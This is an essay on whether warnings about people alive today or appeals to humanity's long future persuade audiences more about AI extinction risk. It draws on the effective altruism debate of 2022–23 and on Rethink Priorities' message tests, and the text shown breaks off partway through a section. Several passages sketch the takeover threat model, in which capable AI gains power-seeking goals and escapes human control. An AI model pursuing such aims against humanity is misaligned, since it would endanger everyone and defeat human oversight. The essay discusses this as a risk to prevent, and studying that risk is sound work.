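# Do warnings about people alive today or appeals to humanity's long future persuade more people to take AI risk seriously?

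## What are the two ways of describing AI risk, and what does it mean for one to persuade?

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners believe that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. In the usual account, companies build systems that surpass people at most tasks, nobody finds a reliable way to control them, and the systems end up pursuing aims incompatible with human survival. Advocates who want governments and companies to guard against this have two main ways of describing it. They can stress the lives of people alive today or the long future humanity may still have. Social scientists call this framing, which means describing the same issue by stressing one consideration rather than another.

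Take a law that would oblige AI companies to pass independent safety tests before they release their most powerful systems. An advocate might argue for it like this:

> Companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control. If they get it wrong, it could kill everyone alive, including you, your family, and everyone you know. They should have to pass independent safety tests first.

Or like this:

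> Human history has barely begun. People could live on Earth for hundreds of thousands more years, and most of the people who will ever live are still to come. AI that nobody knows how to control could take all of that away. Companies should have to pass independent safety tests first.

The pitch about everyone alive uses the present-generation framing, and the pitch about human history uses the long-future framing. Both rest on the claims that powerful AI is coming, that it has a real chance of ending in disaster, and that tests would lower that chance. To be persuaded by the present-generation pitch, a listener who accepts those claims only needs to want people to go on living. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made this point in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a post that contributed to a debate among advocates over whether to drop the long future from the pitch. The present-generation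 pitch is less persuasive to anyone who expects to die before the danger arrives, and Alexander aimed it at readers under about 50.

The appeal to humanity's long future depends on more claims. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) base the argument on the claim that an enormous number of people could live in the future and the moral claim that how much something matters does not depend on when it happens. They also have to answer the objection that nobody can predictably influence the distant future. A listener can believe everything said about the danger of AI and still reject the argument at any of these points.

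The extra premises make the stakes much larger. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If a measure lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, it saves 80 lives in expectation when we count only the 8 billion or so people now alive, and 100 million on Bostrom's count. Someone who counts only the living therefore needs to think the danger fairly likely before ranking it above other problems, while someone who gives future people full weight may not.

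Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows the same difference. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the 99% war already causes nearly all the loss. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone also removes all the history that would have followed.

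Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of future generations makes extinction worse. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that early extinction looks enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear what follows on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On such a view, people who never come to exist may have lost nothing, but the deaths of people alive today would be just as bad. Someone who holds this view can therefore reject the appeal to humanity's long future and still accept the warning about people alive today.

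### Existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe

The term "existential risk" causes most of the confusion over vocabulary in this subject. Bostrom's standard definition covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He divides these risks into four classes: humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, which would fit the definition even if everyone survived.

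American law defines "existential risk" more narrowly. Congress enacted its definitions in December 2022, and they appear in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*). An existential risk there is only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation, or set it back, on a world scale. Under these definitions, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Philosophers and officials may therefore mean different sets of disasters when they say "existential risk". Below, the term has Bostrom's wide meaning, and "extinction" is meant literally.

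Bostrom's concept of existential risk gets its special weight from the future that would be lost, while Alexander uses "existential risk" for the pitch that you and everyone you know might die. Neither usage is wrong, but readers can't tell from the label alone which framing an audience heard, so they need to see the actual wording.

### Longtermism, weak and strong

Longtermism is the moral view behind the long-future framing. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, at first for the bold claim that effects on the very long-run future matter more than anything else about our actions. MacAskill (2019), in *‘Longtermism’*, then argued for a milder meaning, partly because most people would probably find the mild claim attractive, while even supporters of the bold one admit that it is unintuitive. Environmentalists make a similarly mild claim when they say that protecting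 the environment is important, without saying that it always comes first. On the definition MacAskill settled on in 2021, longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority today. This view is also called weak longtermism, to distinguish it from strong longtermism, which holds that improving the long-term future is *the* key moral priority.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the strong view more exactly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts at a surprisingly distant date, which they suggest setting at 100 years from now, and has no fixed end. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) write in *Essays on Longtermism* that the effects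 that count may lie "thousands or even millions of years hence".

Even specialists use the term "longtermism" loosely. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say they use the word alone to mean the strong view. The distinction matters for persuasion because an advocate of the testing law needs only the weak view. The listener has to accept that people in later centuries matter enough to justify some cost to companies now, but not that they outweigh everyone alive today.

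### Two neighbouring framings

The next-generation framing, which appeals to the audience's own children and grandchildren, falls between the two main framings. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill quotes a message about the odds that "your children or grandchildren" will face some great threat. That message doesn't require concern for strangers in the year 30,000, and by the 100-year yardstick it is hardly about the far future, since a child born in 2026 could live to see 2126. The boundary with appeals to the far future is blurred, though, because another message MacAskill quotes continues from our children's children to "the children of their children", whom no one alive today will meet.

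The present-harms framing describes AI through damage that people already feel or expect soon, such as lost jobs, discrimination by automated systems, or chatbots that harm teenagers. It is easy to confuse with the present-generation framing, which also concerns people alive today but warns that everyone could die. A warning that mentions children can use either the present-harms or the next-generation framing. For example, a warning about a chatbot harming a teenager describes a present harm, while a warning about the world that teenager will inherit is a next-generation appeal.

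Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, give good reasons not to sort these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" risks, as many writers do. Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and systems that escape control could do serious damage within a decade. They also describe a quarrel between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction, but find that the two groups overlap and support many of the same policies. An advocate can use more than one framing in a single speech, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one persuaded the audience.

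### What counts as persuading

Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, takes over a definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, where that person has some freedom to resist. A simple model in the same article shows how a framing could manage this without giving anyone new facts. A person's attitude to a thing is a weighted sum:

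Attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Each v is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is in one respect. Each w is how much weight the person gives that respect at the moment. The weights add up to 1, and framing works by changing them.

Suppose a voter scores the testing law +4 for protecting people alive today, +1 for protecting distant generations and −2 for slowing down useful products. If the present-generation pitch produces weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the voter's attitude comes to 2.0 + 0.1 − 0.8 = +1.3. If the long-future pitch swaps the first two weights, it comes to 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.8 = +0.1, which is close to indifference. For a voter who scores both kinds of protection at +4, both pitches produce an attitude of +1.6. A framing can only change how much weight the audience gives to values it already holds, unless the message also changes the scores, for instance by convincing the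 voter that the danger is greater than they thought.

Researchers who test messages measure different outcomes. The table lists six, from liking a message to acting on it. Its figures are invented for an imaginary experiment in which 1,000 people read each pitch and another 1,000 read neither.

| Outcome | What the researcher asks or records | Present-generation pitch | Long-future pitch | No pitch |
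|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the message | Did you like reading it? | 35% | 60% | – |
| Rating it persuasive | Would it convince most people? | 64% | 48% | – |
| Changing a belief | Could AI wipe out humanity this century? | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| Supporting a policy | Do you favour the testing law? | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| Ranking the issue higher | Is AI among the country's three biggest problems? | 9% | 6% | 6% |
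| Acting | Did the person write to a legislator? | 2% | 5% | 3% |

Which pitch is more persuasive depends on the outcome measured. The present-generation pitch did better on belief, but it produced fewer letters to legislators than no pitch at all. The two pitches barely differed in support for the law, which most people favoured before hearing either one. Perhaps the prospect of universal death convinced and alarmed readers but also left them feeling that a letter would make no difference. A different story could just as easily explain the reverse pattern.

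People can like a message or rate it as persuasive without changing their minds about AI, because both are judgements about the message. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* explains that campaigners collect persuasiveness ratings to gauge a message's likely effect before they launch it. Druckman warns that these ratings are a poor guide to which message actually persuades.

The remaining outcomes concern the listener. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, define a belief as a judgement of probability, an attitude as an evaluation and a behaviour as an overt action. In their account, facts about a thing bear most directly on beliefs, feelings on attitudes, and practice on behaviour. They also predict, though researchers have yet to test this properly, that when people already hold an opposing view, the message that best matches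 the intended outcome may feel threatening and provoke resistance. If that is right, blunt talk of extinction could work on someone who has never thought about AI but fail with someone who has already dismissed the idea.

Believing in the danger may not lead people to support the policy either. MacAskill worries about listeners who learn how powerful AI may become and care only about people alive now. They might notice how much a well-behaved AI could do for them, judge the chance of disaster small by comparison, and support building it faster. The message would then raise the result in the table's belief row but lower it in the policy row.

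Salience, or how highly people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, is also separate from support for a policy. A person can favour the testing law for years without it ever affecting how they vote. The reference entry *Framing Theory* (2009) describes work by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw that linked the importance audiences attach to an issue with the amount of coverage it receives.

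Action is the hardest outcome to achieve. According to Druckman, whether people act depends on how firmly they hold an attitude, what others around them do and approve of, their emotions, and whether they think the action is within their power. A message about a looming loss can raise support for preventing it but also make people less likely to take part, because it reminds them how little time and money they have to spare.

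Which outcome matters depends on the audience. The evidence on AI risk covers members of the public, AI researchers, people choosing a career, legislators and officials. Public opinion matters even when nobody acts on it, because politicians read polls. For researchers and people choosing a career, the aim is usually to change what they work on, so a pitch they only admire achieves little. Legislators can vote for a bill without sharing its sponsor's reasons. Officials may fully accept an argument about future generations but be unable to use it under their agency's rules.

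## Why did advocates debate dropping longtermism from their pitch in 2022 and 2023?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It supplied many of the people and much of the money for early work on AI risk. By the spring of 2022, the long future had become part of its branding. Donors could give to a Long-Term Future Fund, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had set up a Future Fund to improve "humanity's long-term prospects", and MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book making the case for longtermism to general readers. Introductory courses and talks often covered longtermism too.

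Some advocates thought longtermism made it harder to persuade people. They believed that AI might kill everyone within a few decades, and they didn't see why anyone needed a view on the distant future before worrying about that.

### The case for leaving the philosophy out

In *Post 45*, Neel Nanda (2022), who had recently started work at the AI company Anthropic, urged fellow members of the effective altruism (EA) movement to "simplify EA pitches to 'holy shit, x-risk'" (x-risk is existential risk). He argued that most of what the movement asked of newcomers followed from two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. In his view, anyone who accepted either claim had enough reason to consider a career reducing that risk.

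His argument for the 1% goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. Evolution produced it through a very inefficient search, and under awkward constraints such as scarce energy and the width of the birth canal.
2. Engineers don't face those constraints, so they can plausibly match the brain, and nothing makes human intelligence the upper limit.
3. They could plausibly do so within his lifetime. The field was less than 70 years old, and by his estimate it takes 10 to 30 years to work through each major approach.
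4. It is notoriously hard to give such a system the right objective. A system that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power might have reason to compete with people for control.
5. Humans could end up like gorillas, which survive mainly because a more intelligent species wants them to.

Nanda thought this was plausible enough to justify an estimate of 1%, though not obviously right. His own estimate was 10–20%. For pandemics, he asked readers to imagine Covid with smallpox's 30% death rate, and then a pathogen engineered to be worse than anything in nature.

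The remaining moral step is small, because people already accept that unlikely disasters deserve serious effort. They insist, for example, that bridges and aeroplanes have far less than a 0.1% chance of failure. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Nanda had some sympathy for person-affecting views and didn't really consider himself a longtermist, yet he worked full-time on AI safety. He thought each extra claim in a pitch could lose more people. If half of an audience accepts that AI is dangerous, and half of those people also accept that future people count equally, a pitch that relies on both claims keeps only a quarter of the audience.

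This argument shows that the problem is large, but not whether one more researcher or another million dollars would make it smaller, which someone choosing a career or a charity needs to know.

Alexander made a similar case that April and added that caring about the far future rarely changes what a thoughtful person would do. To find a case where it would, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive today, while a longtermist strongly prefers preventing the war. Alexander doubted that real choices look like this. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves about 7,000 present lives on average, and good global health charities could save that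 many for about $30 million. He guessed that spending $30 million on the worst dangers would reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

He also cared about which questions advocates would face from sceptics. If they open with the long future, sceptics ask how anybody could know the effects of their actions on the year 30,000. Opening with the danger leads sceptics to ask whether we are really likely to die soon, which advocates have to answer anyway.

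Claire Zabel applied the same thinking to recruitment. Zabel led a team that tried to bring more people into longtermist work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In a memo written in July 2022 and published in June 2023, Zabel asked colleagues to imagine waking up without their memories and learning that AI might soon threaten everyone. Zabel doubted they would decide that the best way to find help was to teach people a demanding moral philosophy first, and feared that they were losing capable people who found this approach too utilitarian or too abstract.

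Zabel also gave the best evidence for the other side. A surprisingly large share of the people doing useful work on these risks had come through effective altruism, and Zabel knew of relatively few who had come because of the risks alone, although that was less true by 2023. This evidence is hard to interpret because recruiters had spent most of the previous decade using the effective altruist pitch and had hardly tried pitching the risks alone. Zabel therefore asked for experiments and a moderate shift of effort toward that second pitch, but wanted to keep recruiting through effective altruism too.

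### Goals, means and people who change their minds

MacAskill replied to Alexander as the first reviews of his book came in, so he had a stake in the answer. He doubted that anyone could work out the better pitch by reasoning alone, because audiences can react in radically different ways to phrases that mean nearly the same thing, such as "we care about future generations" and "we care about the unborn." He cited message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities as a sign that the two pitches did about equally well, and suggested promoting both.

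He himself preferred longtermism, because he thought movements should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour. If animal advocates tell people to eat less meat for their health, for example, some will act on that argument by switching from beef to chicken. This is healthier, but it moves the advocates further from their goal, because producing the same amount of meat from chickens means killing many more animals.

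MacAskill feared the same kind of problem with AI, where self-interested listeners might end up wanting it sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years, thinks well-behaved AI would double that to 80, and sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it arrives. Building AI gives this person an expected 0.9 × 80 = 72 more years, compared with 40 if nobody builds it. Building it is in this person's interest as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%.

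The same person should still support the testing law. If a year of tests halved the danger, the expectation would rise to 0.95 × 80 = 76 years, minus a little for the chance of dying during the wait. MacAskill's worry is therefore a serious problem for advocates who want to stop AI permanently, but a smaller one for those who want companies to be more careful. Concern for the long future doesn't guarantee caution either. One commenter under Alexander's post noted that someone who simply adds up welfare might accept a 99% chance of extinction for a 1% chance of a glorious future across the universe, even if the alternative were five billion safe years on Earth.

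MacAskill also imagined AI progress slowing for a decade. People who had joined out of fear would then drift away, and the advocates who had frightened them would get a bad reputation. By late 2026, however, the warnings had become more urgent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

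A pitch about imminent death still depends on a forecast. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put a 10% chance on AI killing all humans within ten years if proper safeguards are lacking. If this has not happened by 2036, Hubinger's estimate may still have been reasonable, but people who remember the headline may not think so.

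Another participant told MacAskill that nobody can work on AI risk without accepting arguments about AI, and that people who accept those arguments hardly need longtermism. On this view, leading with longtermism only gives people one more argument to accept. A different commenter, who often talked to newcomers, found that newcomers took the basic ideas of longtermism seriously much more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally. If that is common, starting with longtermism might make people willing to listen to the claim about AI. Both commenters were reporting impressions from conversations inside the movement, which are weak evidence of how voters or officials would react.

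### Does AI still come first if only the living count?

In August 2022 Eli Lifland tested Nanda's and Alexander's claim by estimating the cost of saving the life of someone alive today. For AI, he started from an older guess that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%, and assumed the spending would last 30 years, or $3 billion in all. He put the total risk at 10%, so a 1% cut would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, which is equivalent to saving 8 million people alive today. That comes to $375 a life, compared with $4,500 for malaria bed nets and similar work, and the equivalent of $450 for animal welfare.

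On these numbers AI looks twelve times better than bed nets, which seems to support Alexander. Lifland was more cautious because the inputs were so rough. The original guess didn't make clear whether 1% meant a hundredth of the existing risk or a whole percentage point, and the second reading would make AI ten times cheaper. Someone replying to Lifland argued that funders would probably spend tens of billions of dollars on these dangers over the coming decades, so the next donation might achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. That would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 a life, and bed nets could easily be cheaper.

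Lifland therefore argued that ranking these dangers above every other cause may require caring about future people. His estimates support that possibility but don't establish it. Alexander answered that ordinary people don't choose between causes this way. If they had a chance to stop everyone they love from dying, he argued, they wouldn't first compare the cost with that of improving conditions for farmed chickens.

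Both can be right, because they had different listeners in mind. A donor who wants to do the most good with $10,000 has to compare causes, so Lifland's doubts matter to them. A voter who hears about the testing law only has to decide whether the tests are worth some delay, and nothing in Lifland's estimates implies that voters need longtermism to decide that.

Concern for future people also affects which precautions look worthwhile. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that a war killing everyone is far worse than one killing 99% has a much stronger reason to pay for shelters that would keep a few thousand people alive. Nanda said he cared less than longtermists do about the difference between these outcomes, because the collapse of civilisation seemed terrible enough to him.

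### Hope and religious belief

The psychology professor Geoffrey Miller agreed with Alexander that most outsiders would find the danger more vivid and urgent than appeals to the long future. His defence of longtermism, in a comment on Alexander's post, was mostly about people who already accept the danger. He argued that they can burn out or lose hope, and that a picture of a future worth reaching may keep them going. This is a reason for advocates to talk about the long future among themselves, but it is little help in deciding how to open a conversation with a stranger.

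Miller also had new audiences in mind, such as Christians. He argued that those who expect an eternal afterlife already plan for a very long future, and that the end of the world may not frighten them much. They might care more about how many souls could still come to exist and be saved. Readers who had grown up in churches were unconvinced. One recalled learning that God controls everyone's fate, so believers answer for their own souls and not for the number of other people's. Another thought Christians would respond better to the idea of stewardship, which means using the abilities and opportunities God has given them wisely.

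Miller called his view a hunch and said that researchers should find out how many people respond better to hope than to alarm. He also warned that a future full of machine minds might appeal to effective altruists, who tend to enjoy science fiction, but strike religious or conservative listeners as not worth saving. An advocate who wants to inspire those listeners has to describe a future they would recognise as human.

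### Is it honest to lead with a reason that isn't your own?

Nanda could honestly appeal to present lives because they were his own reason for working on AI. That appeal is harder to make honestly for an advocate who cares mainly about the long future but tells an audience only that they might die. Alexander thought that philosophers who are longtermists should say so, but defended the appeal to present lives in conversations with everyone else. Lifland found it somewhat dishonest to suggest that present lives alone settle the matter when that was so unclear. Zabel worried instead about recruiters who introduce people to a general movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on AI.

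An advocate who believes both reasons isn't lying if they give only one. A doctor who worries mainly about what smoking costs the health service can still truthfully tell a patient that it may kill them. The doctor would mislead the patient only by exaggerating the danger, or by pretending to have no other motive when asked.

An advocate's unstated reason matters more when it could lead them to want something the audience would hate. Longtermists and frightened parents can both support the testing law. But if a company built AI that reliably did what its makers wanted, and they wanted to replace humanity with happier machines, the parents would be horrified, while someone who cares only about total welfare might approve.

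Critics were making almost exactly this accusation by 2026. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, calls the movement too open to handing the future to AI and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Many longtermists would reject such a trade, and the weak longtermism that MacAskill promotes doesn't require it, but an audience can't know which kind of longtermist is speaking unless someone explains.

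Hiding the philosophy may not work for long anyway. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who has become one of the movement's fiercest critics, complains in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that journalists keep giving a platform to people who warn about AI without knowing much about the worldview behind the warnings. Alexander had hoped that talking about existential risk would forestall attacks on longtermists' priorities, but it can't do that once critics also ask what the speaker believes.

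Lifland's advice deals with much of this problem. He suggested opening with the danger, then explaining that part of the reason to care so much is the long future humanity could have if it survives. A commenter under Alexander's post likewise thought it most honest to be open about both the philosophy and the facts. This approach keeps the simple opening that Nanda and Alexander wanted without recruiting people under false pretences.

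### What advocates did next

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks runs, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat the risk that AI causes extinction as "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

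A longtermist could sign the sentence to protect the future, and someone like Nanda could sign it to protect people alive today, because it mentions neither future generations or humanity's potential nor the deaths of readers and their families. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does shift the emphasis somewhat towards the present, since people already fear both for their own sake. The centre wanted the statement to open up discussion and show how many experts took the danger seriously, so much of its force came from its signatories. We can't judge from its effect which framing works better.

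Open Philanthropy changed its labels in the same year. In its review of 2023, it said it had renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because AI and pandemics "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". Zabel's old team, once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", became the "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" programme. The new names were very close to what Zabel had recommended. Open Philanthropy's stated reason concerned only how soon the dangers might arrive, but reputation may have played a part too, since FTX had collapsed in a fraud scandal in late 2022 and its founder had been a prominent backer of longtermist projects.

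The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, later dropped the word "risks" from the name of its AI programme too. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) said that "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI", partly because some people had thought the funder opposed technology. It also mentioned the principle of saying what you are for rather than what you are against. Most of the money still went to preventing catastrophes. The two name changes, first away from the distant future and then away from fear, suggest that the funder saw drawbacks in emphasising either.

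Public warnings about the danger to everyone alive became much blunter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anybody builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they insist that they aren't exaggerating. This is the present-generation framing in its purest form. Nanda needed readers to accept a 1% chance of extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares tell them to expect it by default, so a reader who would have agreed that the danger deserves attention may still reject the book's main claim.

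Nanda's version of the argument has also lasted. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Like Alexander, he uses "x-risk" to mean that AI kills everyone.

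MacAskill moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025, his *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* introduced a series of essays published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be only 10% as good as the best one possible. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times larger. The result depends heavily on the inputs, and MacAskill says the argument fails for anyone who thinks disaster is very likely.

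On persuasion, the same essay largely supports Alexander. MacAskill writes that most people really don't want to die, but have little desire to make sure people thousands of years from now avoid some subtle moral mistake. He sees this as a reason to work on the quality of the future, since so few others will. He also says he has left out one obvious reason to prevent catastrophes, "not wanting yourself and all your loved ones to die", and that it still matters.

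Alexander's claim that the two outlooks recommend nearly the same work has become harder to defend. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift among longtermists over the past few years towards dangers such as an extreme concentration of power. A recruit who joined because AI might kill everyone may have little interest in some of this work, as MacAskill warned in 2022. Advocates could still argue for the work on power by appealing to people alive today, since few people want to live under a permanent dictatorship, but they would need a different warning from "everyone dies".

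## Which does the public prefer when the two framings are tested side by side?

MacAskill and the advocates he was answering disagreed about how strangers would react to their pitches, which they could only settle by testing them. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, published by Rethink Priorities in November 2024, reports three pilot studies with about 4,700 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. People clearly preferred work to prevent catastrophes to longtermism, which counts against longtermism as a brand. The studies don't show whether warnings about people's own deaths work better than warnings about humanity's lost future, because Rethink never told participants that they and everyone they know could die.

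Participants scored each item from 1 (strong dislike) to 7 (strong liking), so 4 is neutral. Rethink weighted the answers to match each country's adult population on traits such as age, education, region and politics.

### Does it hurt to mention extinction?

One study surveyed about 1,400 US adults on eight causes, from AI to the welfare of farmed shrimp. Rethink wrote two descriptions of each cause, a moderate one and a "controversial" one that it expected to be less popular. Each person saw one of the two, chosen at random, so about 700 people rated each description. Without seeing the cause's name, they rated how much they would like a movement that promotes giving resources to it.

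The moderate description of work on AI was "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The controversial one was "working to prevent possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence", with a warning that AI "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was no gap for climate change or pandemics. Rethink put AI in neither group, so the AI version that mentioned extinction probably lost some support, but not much.

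In the pandemic test, the controversial version also warned of "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it as much as a version about strengthening health systems, so talk of humanity's end doesn't always put people off. Rethink suspected that Covid had made such a warning sound less alarmist about pandemics than it would about other threats.

The comparison for AI is harder to interpret because Rethink changed two things at once. The moderate version includes research and regulation as the remedy, while the controversial version includes no remedy and mentions extinction. Someone who preferred the moderate version may have disliked the word "extinction" or liked knowing what the movement would do. Extinction also fits both framings, since it would kill everyone alive and rule out all later generations.

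### Longtermism by name and by description

In another study, Rethink randomly split about 2,100 US adults into three groups. It showed 690 people only the names of nine ideas, 696 people only descriptions, and 710 people both. The ideas included effective altruism, existential risk reduction and longtermism. For comparison, the list also included "positive action", a vague item that hardly anyone would object to.

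Rethink described longtermism as the view that a key moral priority today is "positively influencing the long-term future", and it described this future as "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". This is the weak longtermism that MacAskill promotes. Rethink described global catastrophic risk reduction as a field working against dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes and "dangerous technological developments that place civilization at risk". It gave existential risk reduction exactly the same description, which didn't distinguish human extinction from a lesser catastrophe.

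People were warmer towards nearly every name on the list, except "longtermism", when it came with an explanation, mainly because more of them stayed neutral when they saw only a name. Without an explanation, "global catastrophic risk reduction" still did fairly well, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did rather badly and "longtermism" did worse. When Rethink asked people for their favourite and least favourite names, more chose "longtermism" as their least favourite than any other name, and fewer chose it as their favourite.

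In the British study, about 1,200 people rated seven items, this time always shown with both a name and a description. Rethink published the wordings on the page for a prediction market, *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?* The table gives the four average scores that Rethink later quoted in a discussion of the results, and Rethink's estimates of how many people would rate AI safety above each of the other items.

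| Item | How Rethink described it | Average score | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation" | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | A field that reduces risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | A movement that uses evidence to choose where to donate | 5.65 | 61% |
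| Longtermism | A view about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness did about as well as the two items at the top, while effective altruism and climate change action did about as well as effective giving. Longtermism was far behind. Rethink estimated that around 70% of people would choose effective giving, the next-lowest item, over longtermism if they had to pick one.

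Rethink calculated the figure from people's ratings, without asking anyone to choose between the two. The measure it used equals 50% when two items do equally well, and measures of this kind usually split ties evenly. If ties were split this way, the estimate would still be 70% if, for example, 55% of people rated effective giving higher, 15% rated longtermism higher and 30% rated them the same. On average, British adults rated longtermism slightly above neutral, but lower than everything else on the list.

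When Rethink asked which topic people would most like to learn about, global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety came top and longtermism again came last. Pandemic preparedness, which people had rated highly, did poorly on this question, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics. The topic people like best may therefore not be the one that gets them to click on a link or come to a talk.

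Younger people liked longtermism more than older people did, both in the British study and among the Americans who saw a description of it. It still did badly among the young, though, and the American trend is uncertain because the youngest and oldest groups were small. A forum post called *older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports a similar pattern in answers to questions about saving one life today or a larger number in 500 years. If the pattern is real, longtermism is a somewhat better pitch to students than to the older people who hold most political offices.

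### How well did forecasters predict the results?

Results like these can seem obvious afterwards. Before publishing its findings, Rethink tested whether people could predict them by opening six markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on uncertain questions.

| Question | Market's favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do UK adults like effective giving or AI safety more? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
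| Do UK adults like effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction more? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Do UK adults like effective giving or pandemic preparedness more? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Would more UK adults like to learn about AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| Do US adults prefer the name "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction"? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
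| Do US adults prefer the name "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction"? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

The favourite lost in four of the six markets. If the stated chances had been right, about four favourites should have won, and the chance of two or fewer winning was only about one in eleven. The result is less surprising than those odds imply, because the questions overlap. Someone who underestimated how much the British public likes preventing disasters would have got three of them wrong.

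The bettors correctly predicted that people would prefer the name "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", but they wrongly expected British adults to prefer general ideas about doing good to work on specific dangers. This error supports MacAskill's warning that people who know these ideas well find it hard to guess how they sound to everyone else. The result is less encouraging for his preference for longtermism, because respondents liked plain descriptions of the dangers more than his side might have hoped.

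### Why this isn't a clean test of the two framings

A clean test would change only the thing of interest. Rethink's descriptions of longtermism and its rivals differed in several other ways.

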